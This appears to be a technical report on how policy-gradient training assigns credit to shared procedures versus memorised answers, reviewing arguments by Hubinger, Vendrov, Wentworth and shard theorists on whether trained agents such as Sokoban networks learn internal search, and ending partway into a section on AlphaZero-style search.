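A policy gradient divides credit between a procedure and a set of stored answers according to the sizes of the derivatives. The very small model below illustrates this but does not describe any real agent.

There are 100 equally likely levels, and in each one the agent makes a single choice between a right move and a wrong move. The right move earns a reward of 1 and the wrong move earns nothing. A signal of strength 1 starts at the target and spreads towards the agent, and each tick multiplies it by a weight w, the gain. After three ticks it arrives with strength w³. The network also has a separate weight h_c for each level c, which starts at 0 and simply adds to the score of the right move on that level. The probability of the right move is

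p = sigmoid(2w³ + h_c),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight w stands for a reusable procedure and the h_c for memorised answers. The spreading signal isn't a full search, since it doesn't compare alternatives, but like a search it repeats one operation and works the same way on every level.

The expected return is the average of p over the levels. Its derivative with respect to w is p(1 − p) × 6w², because w affects every level. Its derivative with respect to a single h_c is p(1 − p)/100, because that weight affects only one level in a hundred.

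A gradient step changes each weight by a small step size times the derivative of the return with respect to that weight. To first order, each change raises the return by the step size times the square of that derivative. The table leaves out the step size, which is the same for every weight.

| w | p | Gradient on w | Gradient on each h_c | Gain through w | Gain through all 100 h_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
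| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.0025 | 0.136 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0006 |

At w = 0.5, the step gains about 225 times as much return through the shared procedure as through all the memorised answers together. At w = 0.1, it gains more through the memorised answers. At w = 0, the gradient on w is exactly zero in every episode, so the randomness of training can't move w away from zero, and the agent can improve only by memorising.

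The two kinds of improvement also differ in how they affect levels the agent has never seen. If training raises w to 1 and leaves the h_c at 0, the agent makes the right move with probability 0.88 on any level, old or new. If training instead leaves w at 0 and raises every h_c to 2, the agent does equally well on the 100 training levels but makes the right move with probability only 0.5 on a new one.

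Memorised answers can also keep the procedure from improving. Suppose w is 0.5 but every h_c has already reached 4. The agent then makes the right move 98.6 per cent of the time, so there is little reward left to gain on the old levels, and the gradient on w falls from 0.369 to 0.021. The signal would still be just as useful on new levels.

### When the procedure gets the credit

In the toy model, the gradient on w is large at w = 0.5 because every level uses w. Each episode pushes w in the same direction, whereas an h_c gets a push only when its own level comes up. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzes a different kind of learning, but it supports the idea that sharing speeds learning up. It studies simplified networks in which switches, set in advance for each example, open some pathways and close others. In the main case, the network has to carry information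 from any of seven input channels to any of seven output channels through one shared middle layer. The shared layer's weights become about 2.6 (√7) times as strong as those of the input and output layers. When Saxe and colleagues trained each input with only four of the seven outputs, the network also handled the missing combinations perfectly.

"The Neural Race Reduction" describes learning as a race between pathways through a network, in which shared pathways tend to win. However, its networks learned from correct answers rather than reward, and the researchers chose which pathways were active for each input. The result makes it more plausible that training favours a reusable computation, but doesn't show that a network trained on reward will find one.

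The number of different levels matters for the same reason. With N levels in the toy model, w gains more than the memorised answers when 6w² is greater than 1/√N. This means w must exceed 0.41 for one level, 0.13 for 100 levels, and about 0.013 for the 900,000 levels in the Sokoban training set of Taufeeque and colleagues. Training on many different levels can therefore improve even a very weak procedure more than it improves memorised answers.

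But the weak procedure must already be somewhat useful. The contribution of w is almost flat near zero because the signal passes through three multiplications, and if it fades along the way, it hardly affects the move. Real networks start with random weights, so an exact zero is unlikely, but a search has several parts that may be useless alone. If a network generates lines of play but can't yet evaluate them, generating better lines won't increase its reward. Gradient descent can build such a procedure if each stage is useful by itself. For example, detecting that the next push would jam a box helps on many levels, and detecting this two pushes ahead helps on a few more.

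A useful starting point is harder to reach when a computation needs more steps. If the signal in the toy model needs ten ticks instead of three, the gain through w at w = 0.5 falls from 0.136 to about 0.0001. That is less than the 0.0006 gain from memorised answers, and w has to exceed about 0.56 before the gain through w is larger. Short procedures should therefore be easier to learn than long ones, though once w is close to 1, the signal crosses ten ticks almost as well as three.

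The toy model understates the gain through heuristics because each h_c applies to only one level, while a real heuristic applies to many. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every square of the board, so a detector for boxes in corners is trained on every corner of every level. If we replace the 100 separate weights with ten, each covering ten levels, the gain through them at w = 0.5 rises to 0.006, and the procedure's advantage falls from a factor of 225 to about 22. With a single rule that gave the right answer on every level, the factor would be 2.3. Sokoban has no such simple rule, but it has many widely applicable ones, and unlike a search, they can be useful from the start.

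The size of the difference also depends on the optimiser. Methods such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so rarely used weights can move almost as fast as shared ones. If every weight in the toy model moved by the same small amount, the gain through w at w = 0.5 would still be larger than the gain through the h_c, but only 1.5 times as large.

### Choices that backpropagation can't cross

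At each step, A* expands the position with the lowest f. A slight change in the heuristic usually leaves the same position lowest, so the derivative of this choice is zero. Occasionally the change makes another position lowest, and the derivative is undefined at the point where the choice switches. Backpropagation through this step therefore gives no useful gradient for adjusting the expansion order.

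Random internal choices cause a similar problem. Schulman and colleagues say they block the path from a parameter to the result. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) follows the convention that the gradient through any sampling step is zero.

The recurrent Sokoban agents mostly avoid this, because their only random choice is the move itself. The network's internal activations change smoothly, or nearly so, as the weights change. Williams showed that a network with random outputs and deterministic hidden units can use REINFORCE at the outputs and ordinary backpropagation for the rest. The network can still represent a choice between two lines of play by giving each a strength, say 0.8 and 0.2, and training can then shift the balance gradually. Such a network would explore several lines at once, with different strengths, where a handwritten search might follow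 one and drop the rest.

If the internal choices must be discrete, the algorithm can treat each one as an action and apply REINFORCE. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Schulman and colleagues note that its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (2022) describes an alternative, which is to replace the discrete choice with a continuous approximation such as Gumbel-Softmax and backpropagate through that. MCTSnets, which are networks with a partly built-in tree search, give each step of the search its own share of the credit.

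An experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how much backpropagation contributes. They turned every unit of a small network into a separate agent that sampled its output at random and learned by REINFORCE. All the units received the same reward, the accuracy of the network's final prediction. On two standard tasks, recognising handwritten digits and estimating house prices, these networks learned, but their performance levelled off below that of networks trained by backpropagation. Adding several kinds of baseline did not close the gap.

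Randomness in the inner layers slowed learning. When Gupta and colleagues made only the output layer random and used backpropagation inside, the network did about as well as an ordinary one. When they averaged 50 random runs for each update, the fully random network learned almost as fast as with backpropagation. The individual updates pointed in the right direction on average, but each was too noisy for the network to learn quickly. A three-layer network whose units could only be on or off matched backpropagation, with over 99 per cent accuracy, but only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

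### Long chains and cut-off gradients

Backpropagating credit through many ticks multiplies many derivatives together. The product shrinks towards zero if most of them are smaller than 1, and can explode if most are larger. In the toy model, this product is the factor w². Gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, reduce the problem by letting stored values pass from one tick to the next almost unchanged.

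Unrolling a long episode also takes memory and time, so programmers often cut the unrolled network into shorter pieces. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient and keeps the network from learning to retain information for longer than one piece. Suppose the learning algorithm unrolls a 40-step episode 20 steps at a time. At step 1, the network computes that the near box must wait and stores this in its hidden state. At step 35, it pushes the box into the bend based on that stored information. The gradient from the push reaches back at most 20 steps, so it gives no credit to the computation at step 1.

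Training can still strengthen the plan through the agent's early moves. Cutting off the gradient doesn't cut off the return, so moves in the first few steps get credit for the finished level. If the plan also made the agent walk past the box at step 2, reinforcing that move strengthens the computation that produced the plan. A plan that affects no moves until much later isn't strengthened this way. This suggests that training will more easily produce agents that plan just before they need the plan, or that keep rebuilding it as they go, than agents that plan once and wait.

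Al-Hafez and colleagues avoid unrolling by having the policy sample its next hidden state along with its action. The gradient then contains ∇log π(aₜ, zₜ₊₁ | sₜ, zₜ), where a is the action, s is the environment's state and z is the hidden state. This term involves only the current step. The estimate is unbiased and avoids the vanishing gradients of long sequences, but sampling the hidden state adds noise. To reduce this noise, they train a critic to score changes to the hidden state as well as actions. The critic could in principle learn that a particular change to the hidden state was worth making, but they tested the method mainly on simulated robot movement, not on puzzles.

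### Noise and undeserved credit

Even with a smooth network and complete unrolling, the return gives noisy estimates of the gradient. In the toy model at w = 0.5, the true gradient on w is 0.369, and single-episode estimates have a standard deviation of 0.33. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.09. With a baseline, even a wrong move is informative, because training makes that move less likely and so strengthens the signal that favored the other move.

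Sparse rewards make learning much harder. Suppose the agent has to make ten such choices correctly in a row and gets a single reward at the end. It then succeeds in about one episode in 317. The gradient on w drops to 0.021, while the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.37, so the agent must average over more than 300 episodes to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. The baseline hardly reduces this noise, because almost every episode fails and the expected return is therefore nearly zero. Smaller rewards along the way, such as the +1 for each box on a target, provide more feedback, but in the level with the bend they also reward the wrong order.

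Discounting also reduces noise, but it gives actions less credit for their distant consequences. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, describe it as a rule of thumb that gives an action less credit the longer ago it happened. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an action 40 steps before the reward gets 67 per cent of the credit it would get without discounting. With a factor of 0.9, it gets 1.5 per cent. Heavy discounting would therefore remove much of the reason to look far ahead, which is the purpose of search.

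REINFORCE also gives credit to actions that preceded a success without contributing to it. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment in which the first action alone decides the outcome. Every later action in a successful episode is followed by the same reward but has no effect on it. Williams noted that the version of REINFORCE with a single reward at the end is especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the past steps.

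The same thing can happen inside the network. Suppose that on another level, which has a spare target, the network's internal search makes walking past the near box more likely, but the agent happens to sample the push and it turns out well. Training then makes the push more likely in similar positions, which weakens the search. Or suppose a search and a heuristic both make the same good move more likely. Both get credit, although either would have been enough, and each one's share depends on how sensitive the move's probability is to its weights, not on whether it would work on other levels.

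Over many episodes, the credit that a useless move receives by accident cancels out, because the move precedes failures as often as successes. If a heuristic and a search agree on every training level, they share credit that doesn't cancel out, so no amount of training on those levels will distinguish them.

Backpropagation protects against a problem in Holland's classifier systems, where parasitic rules received credit for being active without contributing to the outcome. A computation in a network gets credit from a move only if changing that computation would have changed the move's probability.

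### Does assigning credit need a model?

Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a more general reason for doubt. When a learner makes a prediction, comparing it with what happened always shows how to adjust it. When a learner acts, the reward doesn't show which actions produced it or what other actions would have earned. For example, a company that earns 100,000 in a quarter can't tell from that figure whether to reward its chief executive. It needs to understand how sales, costs and the wider economy affect its profits.

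Demski calls this the gradient gap. He argues that a learner has to fill the gap with a gradient from a predictor, as an actor-critic method does when it trains the actor on the critic's estimates. In his view, the usual "model-free" methods also depend on models in a loose sense, because they use rerunnable simulators and they assume that rewards in different episodes are independent. He presents the argument as intuitive and conjectural.

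If he's right, learning to plan from reward is close to circular, because the learner needs a model to decide which parts of a complex system deserve credit. A good model is a large part of what it is trying to learn.

A reader replied in the comments that REINFORCE would do reasonably well without a separate predictive component, though it might need more experience. It also wouldn't strictly need episodes, because each time a reward arrives it could strengthen all the actions so far, giving less weight to older ones. The reader expected this to work to some extent but had little confidence in the details. Demski at first regarded this weighting as a model too, and a bad one, because it amounts to assuming that rewards come mainly from recent actions. He then accepted that the mistakes should average out, and that the weights could express how much the agent cares about distant rewards.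 He called REINFORCE a plausible counterexample.

He later added to the essay that an agent can follow a policy gradient without being able to calculate it, as long as its noisy steps point the right way on average. He still doubts whether real life provides enough repetition, because the noise cancels only if the agent gets into the same kind of situation many times, and some situations come up only once in a lifetime.

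The reply seems right for agents like those in Sokoban, because their episodes end, a computer can generate as many levels as they need, and similar situations come up constantly. The training algorithm also has an exact model of the network, with every weight and function, so backpropagation can calculate how a change in one unit would affect all the units after it. The return has to substitute for a model only outside the network, between the move and the reward.

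Demski's argument still matters as a point about efficiency. Meulemans and colleagues developed a method that learns which actions contributed to a reward. For a given state, it divides how often the agent took an action in the cases where the reward followed by how often it takes that action overall, then subtracts 1. If the agent picks up a key half the time, but always picked it up in the cases where it later opened the door and got the reward, picking up the key gets a contribution of 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If it turns left half the time both overall and in the rewarded cases, turning left gets a contribution of 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0.

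In their key-and-door task, this method kept performing well as the researchers put more steps between the key and the door, while the methods they compared it with got worse. They also proved that its estimate is never noisier than REINFORCE's in a simplified setting, where rewards come only at the final step and learning happens only at the first. But the proof assumes that the method's contribution figures are exactly right, and the method also has to learn those from experience.

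## Arguments over whether training favours search or heuristics

A policy gradient will strengthen a search or a heuristic if that search or heuristic makes rewarded moves more likely. AI safety researchers have argued about which one a trained network is more likely to end up with. They reason mostly from general features of training, such as whether it tends to find simple programs. Much of the debate took place in forum posts and comments in 2022.

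### Search as a short description of complex behaviour

The best-known argument for search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*:

1. Some tasks require a very complex policy.
2. Other things being equal, training tends to find simple programs.
3. A search procedure is a short description of complex behaviour, because a program that works out good actions doesn't have to list them.
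4. So training on such tasks will tend to produce search.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze as their example. A list of turns gets longer with every junction, whereas a general path-finding program is the same length for every maze. If each junction offers two possible turns, the list needs one bit per junction. A path-finding program of 200 characters, at eight bits each, takes 1,600 bits, so it is shorter than the list for any route with more than 1,600 junctions. The researchers conclude that if training favoured short programs, it might produce an agent that can solve every maze after training on only one.

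In a similar calculation for Sokoban, the solutions to 900,000 levels take 72 million bits if each solution takes forty moves and each move takes two bits to record. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, which could hold at most about 41 million bits at 32 bits each, so it cannot store a separate solution to every level. But heuristics compress the solutions too. "Keep boxes out of corners" rules out bad moves on every level and is shorter than any search program. Compression is therefore a good argument against a lookup table but a much weaker one against a set of widely useful heuristics.

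Hubinger and colleagues also model the effect of variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on a network that can do x bits of optimisation by itself on whatever level it faces. It divides the rest among N kinds of level, each of which needs its own policy. Each level then gets a total of

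(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Kinds of level (N) | Best x | Bits per level at the best x | Bits per level with no internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In the model, internal search contributes almost nothing with ten kinds of level but everything with a thousand. However, the model assumes that no two kinds of level share any part of their policy. This excludes the heuristics that compete with search in practice, such as a rule about corners, which doesn't have to be learned again for each kind of level. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

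#### Does training find short programs?

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) rejects the premise that training favours short programs. He accepts that gradient descent favours simple solutions in some sense, but he thinks it favours a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which is different from a short description. For example, a thousand weights all equal to 1 have a very short description but a squared norm of 1,000, while a thousand random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 have a long description but a squared norm of about 3.

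John Wentworth defends the premise by arguing that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer of a network's parameters. The parameters it doesn't need can take many values without changing what the network does, so more of the possible settings produce that policy. If one policy leaves 20 more parameters free than another, and each free parameter can vary over a range ten times as wide as a needed one, the volume of settings that produce the first policy is 10²⁰ times as large.

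Vendrov replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that if this were right, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he wrote, they could roughly halve it before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a solution with half its directions free would already occupy a very large region. The free directions may also be combinations of parameters, so there may be no individual parameter to remove. He had some mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features occupy broader regions, and he guessed that penalising the L2 norm would have a similar effect. Vendrov said he would change his mind if the two kinds of simplicity were roughly equivalent, but the exchange ended without a proof.

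Even if short programs have an advantage, gradient descent has to be able to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a path of nearly continuous improvement, and that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all.

An experiment could train identical networks for the same number of episodes on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 different levels, and repeat this with stronger and weaker penalties on complexity. If signs of internal search increased with both the variety of levels and the strength of the penalty, that would support the compression argument. It would be striking support if a network trained on one long maze could solve others, because its reward did not depend on solving them. If the networks instead acquired broader heuristics as variety increased, the pressure towards compactness would be real but would not favour search.

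### The cost of search in a fixed budget

Vendrov's own argument starts from the limits on what a network can compute before it acts:

1. A network has a fixed number of serial steps, a fixed amount of arithmetic per step and a fixed memory.
2. A search spends some of this budget on options that it goes on to reject.
3. The network could use the same budget to run a better direct policy.
4. Gradient descent looks for the best performance within the budget and does not favour short programs strongly enough to make up for the cost of searching.
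5. So training will usually produce something other than search, perhaps a loose collection of heuristics.

He thinks people expect search because they are used to programs written by people. Programmers want code that is short and easy to check, and computing time often costs less than their own. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3,628,800 shuffles to sort ten items. A measure of simplicity that counts only a program's length ignores its running time.

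Vendrov's example budget allows 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. A ten-by-ten Sokoban board takes 50 bytes at four bits per square, so this memory holds 2,000 boards. The forward search described earlier, which uses no heuristic, reaches 531,441 leaves at a depth of 12 pushes, far too many to store. A search from both ends with a good heuristic reaches 128, which would fit easily. The budget therefore rules out crude search on long problems, but not efficient search.

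Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Without shortcuts to learn, a direct policy has little or no advantage over search. A bias towards simplicity could then favour search, and he would expect training to produce an inner search. Sokoban lies somewhere between a random maze and a task that simple rules can solve. It has many useful regularities, but on some boards following any of them leads to the wrong push.

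This exception suggests a broader objection. A network of fixed size runs all its layers even when fewer would be enough, so computation that doesn't improve the direct policy can be used for something else. Heuristics may handle most positions early in training. After that, any further gains in reward come from positions where they fail, and the best use of the remaining capacity may be to compare a few lines of play. Search only has to improve play more than the next heuristic the network could learn, which may be narrow and rarely useful.

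A recurrent network can also do more computation, because it can store partial results and continue later. Hubinger and colleagues say this kind of memory therefore favours learned search. The Sokoban agents with three layers and three ticks have nine layers of computation before each move, but 360 over a forty-step level. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are more limited. A commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* notes that a transformer can use a decision it made earlier in a text only in a layer after the one that made it, and it has only about a hundred layers.

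The two camps partly agree about computing time. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance, and they conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never searches. They also observe that developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it is generally better to do the optimisation during training. They think this does not hold in games such as chess and Go, where the best programs of the time used a handwritten tree search.

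Researchers could test the compute argument by training the same network on the same levels with one, three and nine ticks per move. If Vendrov is right, the network should rarely search under the tightest compute budget, and should rely mostly on heuristics wherever the levels contain reliable shortcuts. A network that compared several lines of play despite a tight budget and plentiful shortcuts would be evidence against him. Finding search in a random maze would not be, because he already expects it there.

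### One procedure for many problems

In a reply to Vendrov, John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, objects that the compute argument applies only to an inefficient kind of search. He calls this kind "babble and prune": generate complete plans, discard the bad ones and repeat. People seldom plan like that. Someone arranging a trip to the grocery store doesn't list possible trips and score them. If their calendar is full and there are shops everywhere, they first find a free hour and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. His argument for expecting search in trained networks runs roughly as follows:

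1. Varied training rewards a system that can handle many problems, and the bias towards compactness favours a few general parts over many special ones.
2. Search can be both general and efficient, because general methods exist for producing heuristics and many heuristics serve a wide range of goals.
3. Solving a problem usually means solving smaller problems of the same form, so a procedure that accepts any goal can be reused on its own subproblems.
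4. So training will tend to produce a reusable search procedure that accepts different goals.

The best-understood way to produce a heuristic is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints, then solve the easier version and use the answer as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a guide to which way to explore first. The Sokoban estimate that adds up the distances from boxes to targets is produced the same way, by ignoring walls and other boxes. Such heuristics depend on the environment, but much less on the goal. For example, a driver can use straight-line distance to plan a trip to almost any city.

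Splitting a problem into subproblems greatly reduces the work when the subproblems are independent. Twelve choices with three options each give 531,441 combinations, but three independent groups of four choices give only 3 × 81 = 243 to check. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. Wentworth calls a procedure "retargetable" if it accepts new goals in this way.

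In Sokoban, the subproblems often interfere. Pushing the near box into the bend solves one subproblem and makes the other impossible. A network that divides the level by box still has to work out the order, which may require comparing whole plans. In the comments, Leon Lang pointed out that Wentworth doesn't explain how the solver finds solutions to each subproblem, and suspected that it usually has to generate and test them. Wentworth replied that this is fine for small subproblems and that most of the work lies in reducing the large problem to small ones. A network would also have to learn which constraints to ignore, since relaxing a problem usefully requires some prior sense of this, as Lang noted.

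Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics is a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the resources it requires. He thought that reuse on subproblems strengthened the case, but only in recurrent networks. A transformer's layers don't usually share weights, so it can't reuse one learned procedure in this way. He still rejected the compression argument, which the first step of Wentworth's argument relies on.

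Thane Ruthenis offered a reason for generality that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations too new for them to have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can solve new problems survive. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this. Training on levels that never repeat similarly favours networks that can handle new levels, but they could do so with general heuristics instead of search.

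If a network has learned a retargetable search, researchers should be able to find a component that it uses for many kinds of problem. Disabling that component should make the network worse at all of them, and giving it a different goal should make it produce a plan for that goal. Finding separate components for separate kinds of problem, each of which could fail without affecting the others, would count against Wentworth's view. He also suggests that a system's general ability might rise rapidly when it first acquires retargetable search, especially if it already has many general heuristics.

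Unfamiliar tasks provide another test. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that language models succeed only on tasks sufficiently similar to those in their training data. On this theory, a task's rarity should matter more, relative to its difficulty, in predicting language models' failures than in predicting people's. One could test a system on chess with slightly altered rules. If the altered game were no harder, a system using a procedure that could take in the new rules should play it about as well as the original. If performance collapsed, the system would probably be relying on patterns specific to ordinary chess.

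### Reward and situation-bound dispositions

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a theory of how reinforcement learning produces values, in people and possibly in AI systems. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. This strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. As an argument about search, the theory runs:

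1. Reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before it.
2. An untrained agent comes across rewards by accident, and the computations active at the time are simple and tied to the situation.
3. Once strengthened, these computations lead the agent back to similar rewards, which strengthen them again.
4. So reinforcement learning first produces dispositions tied to particular situations, and any general planning comes later.

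Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computation that made him reach for a bright red disc. If crying brings a lollipop within view, the reaching computation activates, and the next reward strengthens both crying and reaching. Through many such links, simple dispositions, or shards, grow into larger ones that respond to more situations. Udell says that a small shard is not well described as a planner, because it does little more than recognise a situation and trigger a routine.

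Udell thinks planning develops as shards grow and gain access to a richer model of the world. Reward alone is too infrequent to build such a model, so he expects capable agents to need a second kind of training, in predicting their own observations. Large shards could then anticipate consequences, including how future rewards might change the agent. For example, someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. The agent in this case does compare futures, but to serve dispositions it had already learned. Udell doesn't work out how a routine becomes a procedure for comparing plans.

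For networks trained by policy gradient, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that reward strengthens whatever was active. Udell imagines a crude rule in the brain that strengthens everything new in the last 30 seconds. Backpropagation is more selective, and as the toy model showed, it can give a general procedure much more credit than a disposition that helps in one situation. The claim about order may still hold, because simple dispositions are useful from the start.

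Wentworth and Turner disagree about what training produces, as well as the order in which it develops. Turner expected a range of computations, each active in particular situations. Wentworth thought this could probably be ruled out, because a search with a simple objective would be much more compact. His reply relies on the compression argument, so Vendrov's objections to that argument also apply to it.

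Udell says that shard theory has no good account of why people seem to get better at credit assignment over their lives, which bears on whether an agent can improve the way it thinks. An older person may recognise a bad decision long after making it, without any new punishment. But better concepts should not affect hardwired reward circuitry, so the theory gives no reason for wiser people to learn differently from their rewards. He suggests that shards might influence which thoughts and memories the brain's predictive training uses, and so strengthen themselves or weaken their rivals, but he calls this underexplained. He also thinks that the research programme as a whole will probably not work out.

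Researchers could test the theory by examining copies of a network saved at different stages of training. If the theory is right, responses tied to particular situations should appear first, and early planning should work only in some contexts. A general planning component that appeared as soon as the agent became competent, and worked equally well in all contexts, would be evidence against the theory.

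#### Planning at sufficient scale

Some researchers think planning will emerge from model-free learning regardless of what the early stages look like. Jacob Cannell argues that modern machine learning is increasingly a general search over possible circuits. Those circuits include search algorithms, which are often useful, so he finds it "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems will contain general search.

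The argument depends mostly on the word "sufficiently". Gradient descent may be unable to reach a useful circuit even if one exists, and without an estimate of the scale required, a failure to find search would prove little. The claim would be testable if it included the prediction that larger networks or longer training produce steadily stronger signs of search on the same task.

A reader of shard theory makes a related argument that value estimates come to cover longer periods as training progresses. A common update rule moves the estimate for each position towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next position. In Sokoban, the critic might first learn that the position just before the final push is good, then the position before that, and so on backwards through the level. This process teaches an agent to take account of distant consequences, but it could do so by producing a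 heuristic that identifies good positions without searching ahead.

### What the authors mean by "search"

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Hubinger et al. and Vendrov count a process as search only if it looks through candidates, while Wentworth counts any process that takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it.

| Process | Vendrov | Wentworth |
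|---|---|---|
| A* | A central example of search | Search |
| A person solving a problem through abstractions and subproblems | Not very search-like, since people evaluate few candidates | Search, and a more advanced kind |
| Solving a set of equations directly by elimination | Not search | Search on Vendrov's reading, though Wentworth excludes methods that fit only a few problems |
| A table of stored answers | Not search | Not search, since it fits too few problems |

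A network that planned like the grocery shopper would therefore confirm Wentworth's prediction and still be consistent with Vendrov's. Under this report's definition, the shopper searches if they generate and compare at least some options, such as different free hours.

Vendrov and another commenter ran into the same problem with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its policy network suggests moves before any tree search, although it was trained to imitate the results of tree search. Vendrov was unsure but didn't expect the network to search by itself. The commenter thought it was probably the clearest example of search in any current system. They decided that they were probably using different definitions. *Searching for Search*, from later in 2022, is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers don't know what search is beyond the standard examples.

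Watching an agent play more games won't necessarily settle such cases. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a policy can't be uniquely split into a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that observing the policy in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity. They were studying how to infer people's preferences, but the result supports the view of Hubinger and colleagues that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure.

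Some disagreements would remain even with a common definition. Vendrov and Wentworth disagree about whether gradient descent favours short descriptions, which is a mathematical and experimental question. It is also unclear how often heuristics are so good that search would add little reward, and whether training can arrive at search through small improvements. The answers probably vary between tasks and networks.

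The predictions still agree on which kind of agent is most likely to learn search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search when environments are varied and networks have memory. Vendrov expects it when tasks offer few shortcuts, and he accepts that recurrence strengthens Wentworth's case. A recurrent agent trained on Sokoban levels that almost never repeat meets most of these conditions, so finding search there would be weak evidence about language models or tasks full of shortcuts. Finding only heuristics there would be stronger evidence against the case for search.

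## Agents given part of a search procedure and trained to use it

Gradient descent has trouble building a search from nothing, because some parts of a search may be useless until the others exist. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying some of the parts. They might write the whole search by hand and train only the estimates it uses, or give an agent a model of its environment and train it to decide which moves to try in the model. Experiments with such agents can show which parts of a search training improves once the others are in place, and how credit reaches those parts, but they can't show that training would invent a search.

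### A handwritten loop with learned estimates

AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Programmers wrote the search, and training changes only a neural network that estimates a prior and a value for any position. The prior is a probability for each legal move, based on how promising the move looks before any search. The value is a prediction of the game's result.

The search builds a tree of positions with the present position at its root. For each move a in the tree, it records N(a), the number of times it has tried the move, and Q(a), the average value of the positions it has found beyond that move. It then runs many simulations, each with four steps:

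1. Select. Starting at the root, keep following the move with the highest score, Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)), until the path leaves the tree. P(a) is the prior, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on the new position to get its prior and value.
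4. Back up. Return along the path to the root, adding 1 to each N(a) and adjusting each average Q(a) to include the new value.

When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations from a position with two moves. Twelve followed move A, which has an average value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.6, and four followed move B, which has an average value of 0.4 and a prior of 0.4. A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.68 and B scores 0.4 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.72, so the next simulation follows B. If that simulation reaches a position with a value of −0.6 for the player choosing between A and B, the average for B falls to 0.4 + (−0.6 − 0.4)/5 = 0.2, and the simulation after that follows A.

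During training, AlphaZero plays against itself. The value learns to predict who won, and the prior learns to match the proportion of simulations that the search spent on each move. Suppose this raises the prior for A to 0.9 and lowers the prior for B to 0.1. With the same counts and averages as before, A now scores 0.78 and B 0.48, so the search follows A straight away. The search looks in a different place because the priors in the formula have changed. Training does not change the formula itself, the four steps or the averaging.

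In this design, the network learns each estimate from a known answer, so no credit has to pass through the search. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* that this kind of training usually ignores how the search will combine the estimates. Some older programs were trained with this in mind. Arthur Samuel's checkers player, for example, learned an evaluation function that would give accurate results after a search had used it, but training still changed only the evaluation function.

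A fixed search loop can still become far more efficient as its heuristic improves. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) uses weighted A*, a version of A* that gives the heuristic extra weight, to solve puzzles and planning problems. Each search produces data for improving the heuristic, which then guides the next search. In this data, a dead end gets a fixed penalty, and every position along a solution gets a minimum score based on the number of moves left.

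In three of the four domains whose training Aichmüller and colleagues plot, the searches solved more problems and expanded fewer positions as training went on, although the search algorithm stayed the same. The heuristic sometimes became so good that the search expanded only the positions on its final solution. After training on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the agent could solve problems with 488 blocks without any search, by taking the move with the best heuristic value each time.

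### Learned steps inside the loop

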